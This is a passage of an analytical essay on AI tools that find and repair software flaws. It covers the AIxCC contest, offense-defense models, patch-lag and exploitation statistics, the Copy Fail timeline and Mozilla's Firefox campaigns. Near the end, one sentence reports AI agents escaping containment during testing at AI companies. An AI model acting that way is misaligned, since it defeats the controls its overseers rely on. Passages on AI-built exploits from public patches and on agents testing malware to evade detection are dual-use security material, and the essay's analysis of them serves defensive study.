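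Atlantis appears about 30 times cheaper than OpenAI's system, but its figure leaves out the cost of computing, and most of the flaws it found were not of high severity. On the team's later count of seven flaws, Atlantis cost about $57 per flaw. OpenAI searched Linux, one of the largest and most closely studied programs in the world, for a dangerous type of flaw, and its system also assessed whether an attacker could exploit what it found. Finding a minor bug cheaply in a small library does not show that Atlantis could find a serious Linux flaw for $40.

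A direct comparison would run contest and commercial tools on the same software, with the same models and budget, and count the flaws that maintainers confirmed. PatchBench came close to this for repairs. The contest systems did worse in it, which weakens the claim that the finalists' tools are similarly effective.

The cost of running a tool may matter little to users if someone else pays it. Projects in Patch the Planet receive free ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's models. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged more than $1 billion in subsidised tokens to help defend Ukraine's infrastructure, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*. That valuation may be generous, but it is over 30 times the total AIxCC prize money. A maintainer who downloads Buttercup gets the software free but pays for the model. The finalists' claim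 would matter more to people outside these schemes, or to everyone if the subsidies ended.

### Why one contest cannot settle it

Measuring what AIxCC added would require knowing what the same people and companies would have done from 2023 to 2026 without it. The models improved enormously in those years, so better tools in 2026 could be due to the contest, the models or both. The large AI companies don't offer a clean comparison, because four of them supplied the contest with credits and the rest could read the released code. The finalists were also unusually able before they entered, so they might have succeeded anyway.

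DARPA funded a contest for automatic repair in 2016, before language models could write useful code, and the tools that lasted were mostly for finding flaws. It funded a second contest from 2023, and within a year of the awards several companies were offering repair tools. This rough comparison suggests that language models mattered more than the prize, but the contests differed in too many other ways to be sure.

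The companies may have better evidence. Dated design documents would show whether the engineers of CodeMender or Codex Security took methods from the contest or had already chosen their own by August 2024. Microsoft's internal plans would show whether it intended to build an AI scanner before Kim's team arrived. If Microsoft had already funded a similar project, the contest mainly changed who led it.

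Hiring records could also help, particularly for the teams that narrowly missed the final. These teams were presumably almost as good as the lowest-placed finalists, but did not get the $2 million or the extra year of work. If their members went on to build security tools as often as the finalists did, the money and time probably made little difference. This comparison would not measure the effect of the contest itself, because the losing teams had also spent months preparing for it.

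To judge whether commercial AI would have produced the same tools without AIxCC, researchers would need to compare a similar field that had no prize. One candidate is speeding up slow software, which coding agents now do and which requires many of the same skills: reading a large codebase, changing it and testing the result. If tools for slow code improved as quickly as tools for security flaws, it would be hard to credit AIxCC with much of the progress. The comparison is imperfect because companies worry more about attackers than about slow programs, and would have spent more on security even without the prize.

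DARPA could get a better comparison next time by listing several problems that seem equally ready for a contest, choosing at random which one gets a prize first, and tracking them all. The Royal Agricultural Society's fixed rotation of prize categories gave historians a similar comparison by accident.

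## The argument over whether automated repair favours defenders for good

Tools that find and repair flaws are now widely available, and attackers can use much of the same technology. Optimists expect defenders to eventually remove most of the flaws in important software. That could happen, but only if users install repairs much faster and new code adds flaws more slowly than the tools remove them. If installation stays slow, better tools could increase the share of flaws that attackers exploit.

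### The case for defenders

Defenders can search for bugs before attackers have access to the software. The maintainers of the photo program could run a repair system on a new version before releasing it, and the caption bug would never reach a user. Nobody would have to install a patch, and attackers could not study one to find the bug. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders early access to AI, recommends this kind of scanning for organisations that much of the digital world depends on. It argues that releasing software first and patching it later will work less and less well as attackers speed up, particularly for products with millions or billions of users.

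A company that keeps its source code private has another advantage, since attackers have to work from the compiled program, which is harder to read. Anyone can scan open-source code, but its maintainers still know better than outsiders what the program is supposed to do, which matters more for repairing a flaw than for exploiting it.

One repair also protects everyone who installs it, and it carries over into every later version. Attackers' work doesn't accumulate in the same way. If ten gangs each find the caption bug, they still have only one bug, and none of them can use it on a machine whose owner has installed the patch.

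Bruce Schneier predicted in 2018 that AI would help defence more than attack, at least in the short term. In *AIs as Computer Hackers*, he repeats his reasoning that defence was in the worse position "precisely because of the human components", so it had more to gain as computers took over people's work. He also thought it impossible to know which side would benefit more in the end.

### The case for attackers

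Cary pointed out that full automation would let defenders patch flaws as quickly as they find them, but would also let attackers build exploits equally fast. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions that defenders have to deal with every dangerous flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

A published patch helps attackers too. Anyone who compares the photo program before and after its repair will see the new limit on captions, and can guess that a longer caption triggers a flaw in the old version. An attacker can then build a malicious picture and send it to people who haven't updated, without having searched for the flaw. AI should make this comparison quicker and cheaper, and make it possible for people who couldn't have done it themselves.

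Some machines never get the update. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner may have gone out of business, or the hospital may be unable to take the scanner out of service. Any flaw attackers learn about in its software then stays useful to them for as long as the scanner is running. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, starts from the finding that more vulnerabilities are available than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If that is right, attackers' limited capacity has been protecting many poorly defended organisations, and AI could remove that protection without finding any new flaws.

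Attackers can also tolerate failure better than defenders can. If an attack fails, they try another one, but a hospital can't install a patch that might stop a ventilator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality, a constraint attackers don't face. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment for the US Congress, lists further obstacles to adoption, including cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems.

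### A temporary advantage

More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on 27 August 2026 that takes a position between these two. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". They think defenders have a "defenders' window" until then, when they can use AI to fix weaknesses that have built up over years.

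The letter gives no date for the window to close. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, connects it with security experts' warnings of two to three years of upheaval. Some of the signatories sell AI models and security products and would gain if other organisations followed their advice, which is a reason to examine their argument closely but not to dismiss it.

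The argument that defenders have a temporary advantage is plausible because AI companies have been giving their strongest security models to approved defenders first. Attackers will presumably get models of similar ability later, as other developers catch up. Defenders' work in the meantime could have a lasting effect, since an attacker with a better model can't use a flaw that defenders have already removed from every machine. The signatories hope for lasting improvements, and several of their requests concern installation and new code more than finding flaws. They want organisations to verify that fixes work, replace old systems, set a higher standard for AI-generated code, and find other ways to protect equipment when patching it would disrupt essential services.

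### A simple model

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose developers add b new flaws per year to some collection of software, and defenders find each flaw at a rate of d per year. If d is 0.4, a flaw waits two and a half years on average before a defender finds it. The number of flaws that defenders have not found settles at b/d, where they find flaws as fast as developers add them. If b is 100, that is 250 flaws. Attackers find each flaw at a rate of a per year, and L is the patch lag.

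For attackers to get no use out of a flaw, a defender has to find it before they do, which has a probability of d/(a + d). Attackers must then also fail to find it during the patch lag, which has a probability of e^(−aL). The share of flaws they can use is everything else:

```
share = 1 − [d / (a + d)] × e^(−aL)
```

When a is 0.1 per year and the patch lag L is 0.25 years (three months), defenders find 80% of flaws first. Attackers find the other 20% first, plus about 2.5% of the defenders' finds during the patch lag, so they can use about 22% of all flaws.

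Suppose that AI makes both sides 20 times faster at finding flaws, but users take as long as before to install repairs. Defenders still find 80% of flaws first, but attackers find 39% of those during the three months before the repair is installed. The share of all flaws that attackers can use rises to about 51%. If the installation delay, L, also falls to a twentieth of its length, about four and a half days, the share returns to 22%.

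| Scenario | Share attackers can use | Newly usable flaws per year | Usable at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 22% | 22 | 55 |
| Both sides 20 times faster, same patch lag | 51% | 51 | 12 |
| Both sides 20 times faster, patch lag 20 times shorter | 22% | 22 | 3 |
| The same, with twice as many new flaws | 22% | 44 | 6 |

The last column gives the number of flaws that attackers know about and users have not yet patched. This number falls in the second row, even though the share more than doubles, because defenders now find the flaws much sooner. Attackers get more flaws each year but can use each one for about 12 weeks on average, instead of two and a half years.

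Which column matters more depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that can break into thousands of machines in a few days loses little when a flaw lasts only 12 weeks, but a spy agency that stores flaws for years in case it needs them loses a great deal. Faster tools with the same patch lag could therefore hinder the spies and help the gang.

#### If AI-written code adds flaws

The key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. In the model, this would raise b. The number of flaws would grow in proportion to b, but the share of them that attackers can use would stay the same, as the last row of the table shows.

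Faster installation alone could not make up for a doubling of b. Even if users installed every repair instantly, attackers would still find 20% of the flaws first, or 40 a year, compared with 22 at the starting point. If the patch lag were four and a half days and attackers found flaws 20 times faster than they originally did, defenders would have to find them about 52 times faster than their own original rate to get back to 22 a year.

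AI could also lower b by scanning new code. Flaws that developers catch before release never enter the model, so every number in the table falls except the share. This is probably the best reason to think defenders could gain permanently, because attackers can't do anything equivalent.

#### What a head start is worth

The model also roughly estimates the value of a defenders' window. It starts with 200 flaws that neither side has found. If both sides became 20 times faster on the same day and the patch lag stayed at three months, attackers would get to use about 103 of these flaws, nearly all within a year. If defenders got the faster tools six months before attackers, the number would fall to about 12.

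That is a big benefit from a short delay, and attackers couldn't undo it. But the head start wouldn't protect software written later. Once attackers caught up, they could again use 51% of new flaws, unless users had learned during the six months to install repairs faster.

#### What the model leaves out

The model counts only the flaws that attackers find for themselves. Its most important omission is that they can also learn about other flaws from published patches. If a machine's owner is slow to update, attackers could therefore use nearly every flaw that has a public patch, so the 22% is too optimistic. In practice, some machines are also patched within seconds while others never are, and an average lag obscures the ones that attackers are most likely to choose.

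The model assumes that every repair is correct. If a third left the flaw in place and nobody noticed, defenders would remove flaws only two-thirds as fast, and the 51% would become roughly 56%. The model also assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous and hard to find, and that the two sides search independently.

Finally, many attacks don't rely on a software flaw, so automated repair wouldn't stop them. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices by using stolen and weak passwords.

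### Whether flaws run out

In the model, new flaws keep arriving. Researchers disagreed long before AI about whether repeated searching at least uses up the old ones.

Eric Rescorla took the pessimistic side in 2004. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined a researcher who has just found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a patch, which tells attackers about the flaw and exposes everyone who is slow to install it. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently. Reporting therefore reduces the total damage only if

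```
p × (private + public) > public
```

Here p is the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw, "private" is the damage done while only attackers know about it, and "public" is the damage done after everyone knows. If the public damage is 100 and the private damage is 25, reporting is worthwhile only if p is more than 80%. If faster patching cut the public damage to 25, that threshold would fall to 50%. Rescorla himself noted that automatic patching would make reporting look better.

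To estimate p, he needed to know how many flaws there were. If the supply was limited, people should find fewer flaws in a release as it got older. He collected 1,391 flaws from a public database and grouped them by the year they entered the software. Of the years he looked at, 1997 to 2000, only 1999 had flaws that people found at a clearly declining rate. On assumptions that favoured reporting, he calculated that people would find half the flaws in a release in about two and a half years. But his data were also consistent with an effectively endless supply, in which case p would be close to zero and reporting would only create new attacks.

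In a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Christopher Cramer (2004) objected to Rescorla's inference that rediscovery is very unlikely because there are many bugs and few discoveries. The objection is serious because Rescorla assumed that every flaw was equally likely to be found next. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, two people will often find the same easy ones. Rescorla accepted that some flaws are obvious enough for this to happen, but thought that the large number of remaining flaws would hardly fall.

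Even if Rescorla was right about the supply of flaws, his argument is weaker when flaws are repaired before release, because there are no installed copies to attack. He also made an exception for research into finding flaws automatically, which he thought might well be worthwhile.

#### The OpenBSD study

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found better evidence that flaws do become scarcer. It studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and used the system's complete change history to work out when each flaw had entered the code. Rescorla's database was less reliable for this because it often recorded only the newer versions that a flaw affected, which could make an old flaw seem newer than it was.

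Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD, 87 of which had been there since the start of the study. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which implies that about 42 were still in the code.

The improvement was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws, even though the project was looking hard for them, and developers added another 53 known flaws in the meantime. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how much effort people put into searching, so part of the decline could have come from a loss of interest. Only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data well enough to use.

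Their estimate covers the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. People have since used AI to find flaws that survived years of human review, such as Copy Fail in Linux, and Mozilla found far more flaws in Firefox with a newer model than with its predecessor. Software that seems to have few flaws left may therefore turn out to have many more when the tools improve. If so, there would be no single defenders' window, because each big improvement in the models would start another race for the flaws that only the new models can find. The side with earlier access would have the advantage each time.

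### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. They assumed that a system contains a fixed number of flaws, N, and that nobody adds any more. Each side finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort, and an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found. If A and D are the numbers of flaws that the two sides' efforts would find, the expected number of usable flaws is

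```
min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)] / N
```

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find 10, they will mostly find different ones, and the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25 that the defender missed. If each finds 90, the defender has missed only ten, and the attacker can expect to have nine of those. If each finds all 100, the defender has missed none. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

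This offers a way to reconcile the optimists with Rescorla. When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so fixing the few that defenders find makes little difference to attackers. Rescorla may have been right about 2004 but wrong about a future in which defenders can find nearly every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe knew that their assumption that nobody adds flaws was a strong one. They concluded that the balance would seem to favour defence decisively if tools let defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems and outpace the arrival of new ones. Their formula also leaves out patch lag, since a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. The simple model above gives a less hopeful result for equal acceleration largely because it includes both new flaws and patch lag.

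Garfinkel and Dafoe identified another possible advantage for defenders. Automated tools may duplicate each other's findings more often than people do, which would leave fewer flaws that only attackers know about. If every attacker used the same model as the photo program's maintainers, for instance, a scan before release might let the maintainers fix most of the flaws the attackers could find. Little was known about how often such overlap happens even among people. *Taking Stock* (2017), a study based on more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, called research on rediscovery immature. In the AIxCC final, other people or tools had independently found at least two of the 25 or so real flaws, although nobody was systematically looking for overlaps.

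#### The cost of the next flaw

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic formula, the hundredth flaw takes as much effort to find as the first. But Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that each new flaw took exponentially more time to find, based on a study of almost 300 open-source programs that used more than four years of processor time. Finding the same flaws twice as fast took only twice as many machines. They compare finding new flaws to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get but it becomes harder and harder to find one you don't already have.

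An invented example shows why this could help defenders. Suppose each new flaw costs twice as much to find as the one before, starting at $1. The first ten flaws cost $1,023 in total. If the defender finds and repairs those ten, an attacker using the same fuzzer has to spend $1,024 to find the next one, which is more than the defender spent on all ten. If the search became 20 times cheaper, either side would find only four or five more flaws for the same money.

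Defenders don't have to find every flaw. They may only need to search a little further than attackers can afford to, and they can share the cost because one repair serves everybody. Böhme and Falk argue that the flaws never run out completely, but the remaining ones become too expensive for most criminals. A government with a large budget could still pay for them.

The defender's advantage depends on both sides using similar methods. Böhme and Falk tested only fuzzers. A language model may quite easily find some of the flaws that are hardest for a fuzzer to find, as happened with many of the Java flaws in the AIxCC final. An attacker with a different kind of tool can start with the flaws that tool finds easily, so the defender's earlier work offers less protection.

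#### A model with queues

In the newest of these models, from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), new flaws again keep arriving. The paper uses the same formula for which side finds a flaw first, but adds a queue in which flaws found by defenders wait to be patched, and has attackers who are working on a flaw attract more attackers to it. It measures harm as the average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before the patch is ready.

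In their main example, the number of attackers working on a flaw grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and get them through the patching queue at 0.20. Both defensive rates are higher than the attackers' growth rate, so the harm stays limited, at an average of 34 exploits per flaw. Cosandal and colleagues then use AI to double the rate at which attackers arrive and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. The attackers' growth rate jumps to 0.55, while discovery reaches only 0.50. The average number of exploits becomes infinite. (This doesn't mean that attackers exploit every flaw endlessly. A few flaws that go undiscovered for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average has no limit.)

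They conclude that equal improvements on both sides need not keep defenders safe. That is true in their example, but it depends on what they left unchanged. The attackers' growth rate more than triples because attackers arrive twice as fast but take as long as before to finish with a flaw and leave. If AI also halved that time, the same formula would give an average of about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. If new flaws also arrived twice as fast, the average would be exactly 34 again, because everything would happen at double speed.

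The simple model likewise returns to its 22% when the patch lag shrinks as much as everything else. In both models, equal acceleration hurts defenders only when some part of the process fails to keep up, and the damage depends on which part.

Cosandal and colleagues also work out how a defender should split a fixed budget between finding flaws and patching them. The best split makes the discovery rate equal to the patching capacity left after handling the normal flow of new flaws. Spending more on the faster of the two does little good. If installation is the slow part, as the attackers' case supposes, another prize for finding flaws or writing patches would mostly improve the part that is already fast.

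## What the record of 2025 and 2026 shows about repair and attack speed

Attackers often start using a newly published flaw within days, while organisations typically take weeks or months to install the repair. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws developers find and fix, but there is little sign that it has shortened the wait before fixes are installed, except in some software that updates itself. Attackers ignore most flaws, which limits the damage.

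### From a report to an accepted repair

This delay is the hardest to measure because most published figures start when a flaw becomes public, and by then maintainers have often fixed it. Individual cases vary a good deal. Linux developers fixed Copy Fail in nine days, while some of the bugs that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl were still open after 13 days.

Disclosure deadlines show roughly how quickly researchers expect vendors to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, patched or not (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). In 2028 it will cut the wait to 30 days. A vendor that now needs the full 90 days will have to patch flaws three times as fast, or its users will face a public flaw with no patch.

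### From repair to installation

The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already using, and 107 days to patch others. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) says that the data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they mostly predate the surge in AI-found flaws. The 87-day median is close to the three-month patch lag in the simple model above, but it is counted from disclosure. Patch lag starts when a defender discovers the flaw, so it is usually longer.

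Other measurements give shorter times. Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, analysed more than a billion repair records for Verizon's annual study of data breaches. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the results for flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), quotes another figure from the same study.

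| Source | Measure | Latest result | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, exploited flaws | Median time from disclosure to patch | 87 days | n/a |
| Moody's, other flaws | Median time from disclosure to patch | 107 days | n/a |
| Verizon, as CIS quotes it | Mean time to full resolution | 43 days | 32 days |
| Qualys, flaws on CISA's list | Cases still open 28 days after listing | 35% | 27% |
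| Qualys, flaws on CISA's list | Median time from detection to closure | 9 days | About the same |

Much of the difference comes from when each measurement starts. Qualys counts its nine days from when a scanner detects the flaw on a particular machine, which can be long after disclosure, and presumably leaves out flaws that nobody ever fixed. Its customers may also fix flaws faster than most organizations because they have bought a tool for the job.

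The Qualys records suggest that defenders closed more cases in 2025 but still fell behind. The number of cases, each being one flaw on one machine, rose 78%, from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025. Based on the percentages in the table, defenders closed about 216 million cases within 28 days in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of almost 60%. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, have no near-term prospect of being closed. Abbasi concludes that people can't keep up by hand and need automated repair, which Qualys sells. Some of the growth in cases could reflect a longer CISA list or more machines monitored by Qualys.

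### From publication to the first attack

The published figures for attackers differ even more than those for defenders.

The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 high-severity and critical flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, gives an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation. This is probably a median, because a few late attacks would pull a mean well above three days. For all of 2025, Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of five days and a mean of 28.5 days until a flaw joined CISA's list.

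VulnCheck keeps a broader list, which gives a much longer median time from publication to exploitation. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws with evidence of exploitation that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. Their median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The list includes old flaws that attackers had only just begun to exploit, and a third of the entries are flaws in website publishing systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. Rapid7's figure is more useful to an administrator who has just read about a critical flaw in a server, while Garrity's is a better guide to how long an unpatched flaw stays worth attacking.

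Both companies found that attacks were starting sooner, but they differ on whether there were more attacks. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Garrity found that attackers began exploiting roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in his earlier periods, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. New entries on his list amounted to 1.4% of newly published flaws, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. So most of the repairs that organisations install late fix flaws that nobody has attacked yet.

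#### Attacks before a repair exists

Garrity found that attackers were using 23% of the flaws on or before the day they were published, compared with 29% in 2025. This only approximates the share attacked before a fix exists, because vendors sometimes release a patch before the flaw gets its public entry and sometimes long after.

Google's Mandiant investigators measure time to exploitation from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that exploitation came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

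The average time from patch to first attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers start using three flaws ten days after their patches and a fourth flaw 58 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, although only one of the four flaws was attacked before its patch. Google's and Garrity's figures may therefore describe much the same situation.

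Spies carried out some of the longest attacks on flaws that had no patch yet. *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (Markovic, November 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group spent months exploiting a flaw in vCenter, which companies use to manage virtual machines. Installing patches faster would not have helped vCenter's users during those months, because no patch existed, but a tool that found the flaw before the group did might have.

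### Browsers and cloud services

Firefox has one of the shortest delays in getting fixes to users of any widely used program. Mozilla now updates it weekly and has halved the time between major versions, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on how Firefox patches can help attackers. Most users' browsers then install the updates automatically, although some people put off the restart.

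Mozilla publishes repairs in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and even this delay is now long enough for an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases before the repairs reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing for each. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the six were every version current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Somebody who installed each update on the day it came out would still have been exposed throughout that period.

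This was a research test, and Firefox 159 contained the missing repairs. But the experiment suggests that installing updates promptly may not be enough, because the delay here was on Mozilla's side.

Mozilla has started keeping some tests secret until the patch ships, because a test for a repaired bug can reveal how the bug worked. It also plans to publish repairs for different layers of Firefox at different times. An attacker usually needs at least two flaws to take over the browser, one to run code in the part that displays web pages and another to escape the restrictions on that part. If the repairs for these two layers are staggered, a patch should reveal only half of what an attacker needs. Mozilla has not set a date for this change, and it doesn't want staggering to slow down repairs.

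Cloud services can be repaired even faster, because the company that writes the repair also runs the machines and its customers have nothing to install. Studies of patching seldom cover these repairs, so the argument that cloud services have an advantage is based more on how they work than on measured repair times.

### What the large repair campaigns found

Mozilla's campaign is the best-documented case of AI-led repair in a well-staffed project. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of these for Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 by various means, including Mythos Preview. Some bugs in the campaign were 15 or 20 years old.

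More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Few of the volunteer projects that AIxCC hoped to help could put nearly that much work into repairs.

If Firefox's flaws were running out, later searches should have found fewer. In May Mozilla said it had not yet exhausted them, and the later evidence is mixed. Antipov reports that Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes from February to late October as in the same period of 2025. Combined with Mozilla's earlier monthly figures, this implies an average of very roughly 120 to 220 fixes a month from May to October, well below April's 423. The average could be somewhat higher, since Antipov says only "more than seven times", but Mozilla probably did clear a large backlog in the spring.

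The decline does not seem to have lasted. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026, in Japanese) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws. With a major version about every two weeks, that is a pace of more than 300 a month. Of the 167 flaws, 108 (65%) were high-severity, about the same share as among the flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 (66%). In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a newer model had found another 81 flaws.

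Comparisons between releases can mislead because Mozilla changed how it counts bugs. It used to publish many internally found bugs under one catalogue number, so 316 bugs in Firefox 150 shared just three numbers. Each bug now gets its own, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Catalogue numbers alone would therefore show a huge increase in flaws that is partly due to the new counting method.

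Microsoft's monthly security updates were still growing. They fixed 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 in July, both records at the time, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine put October's total above 1,400. Microsoft's customers now have more fixes to install, but the updates cover many products, so the totals don't show whether any one program is running short of flaws.

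A change in search method can also uncover many more flaws. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266. The agents that shared information used about four times as many tokens, so they found roughly three times as many flaws per token. A project that seemed clean after the first search could still have had flaws that the second would find.

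Anthropic also found that agents tend to act alike where people would try different things. That gives some support to Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that automated searches may overlap, which would help defenders.

The most encouraging evidence of lasting progress may be a change that Mozilla made to Firefox before the campaign. Researchers had repeatedly found ways to escape the browser's restrictions through the same weakness in its design, so Mozilla changed the design. Its logs later showed that AI models had tried that route many times and failed. Redesign removes flaws that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't give attackers a stream of separate patches to study. AIxCC did not require redesign, since its systems earned points for patching one flaw at a time.

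### Copy Fail from discovery to attack

The AIxCC finalist Theori found Copy Fail with the tool Xint Code. The case shows where delays occur even when both the tool and the maintainers are fast. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) credits the tool with only part of the discovery.

Tenable gives the main dates, and UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) confirms them. Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) adds the early review and CISA's listing, and Borecraft (2026) adds the two later dates in May.

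| Date in 2026 | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 0 | Theori reports the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team |
| 25 March | 2 | Developers propose and review patches |
| 1 April | 9 | The repair enters the main Linux code |
| 22 April | 30 | The flaw receives its catalogue number |
| 29 April | 37 | Theori announces the flaw, and working attack code is public within 24 hours |
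| 1 May | 39 | CISA lists the flaw, citing evidence of active exploitation |
| 12 May | 50 | Microsoft plans to update its version of Linux for Windows |
| 15 May | 53 | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies to patch |

The repair reached level 3 in nine days. Linux distributions, which package the kernel for users, then had four weeks to issue updates before the flaw was announced. Some did, but Tenable found that other major distributions had not done so by then. Their users could not yet get the repair from their usual supplier, although it was already in the main code.

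Attackers needed two days at most. Microsoft's security team first saw what it called preliminary testing, so the attacks may have been small initially. An attacker needs an account first, so the flaw is most dangerous on shared computers or after another break-in. But the federal deadline fell two weeks after the listing, so an agency could meet it and still be exposed for the full two weeks.

A better repair tool could have saved at most nine days here. The distributions and their users accounted for the rest of the delay.

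### AI on the attackers' side

Documented attacks in which AI found a new software flaw are still rare. In 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, AI played an operational part, but people still chose the targets. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said that the use of AI to find flaws had exploded but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

GAO concluded in its November 2026 assessment that AI increases the reach and speed of attacks and also helps defenders. The two incidents it highlights are the campaign with stolen passwords and a June 2026 case in which an attacker had several AI agents test malware against security products to learn how to avoid detection. AI did not find a new flaw in either incident, so automated repair would probably not have prevented them.

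Attackers have exploited flaws that defenders found with AI about as often as flaws in general. Garrity identified 1,061 of these AI-found flaws, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. They had exploited one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was overhyped. But his data end in June, only two or three months after the largest programmes started, and exploitation often comes to light much later.

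Attackers' tools have improved since. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. No company can refuse a request to such a model or close the user's account. Johnson reports on tests by XBOW, a company that uses AI to test security, in which cheaper models completed moderately complex tasks that similar models had failed six months earlier. Because these models are cheap, a user can run them many times and sometimes get better results than a more capable model would give.

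In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's web applications, compared with 40% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 also did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it, so defenders may gain less than they used to from keeping a website's code private.

According to Moody's, nobody has publicly documented a criminal campaign comparable to what AI agents did when they escaped containment during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its analysts expect the remaining obstacles, mainly cost and restricted access, to be temporary. Testimony from a June hearing, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), warned that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term", although AI would also help defenders write safer code. That is nearly the opposite of a defenders' window. The figures so far are more consistent with such a window for software companies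 than for the organisations that have to install their patches.

### Hospitals, factories and embedded devices

None of the studies above gives a separate patching time for hospital equipment, factory controllers or other embedded devices. The 87-day median mixes organisations of many kinds, and a ventilator probably receives updates more slowly than an office computer. These devices probably account for some of the 9% of cases in the Qualys records that stay open indefinitely, but Abbasi does not break that group down.

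The evidence is better for network equipment, such as the routers and remote-access devices at the edge of a company's network, which accounted for almost 14% of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data. Google Cloud reports that espionage groups target these devices because they typically lack the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw there for longer without being noticed.

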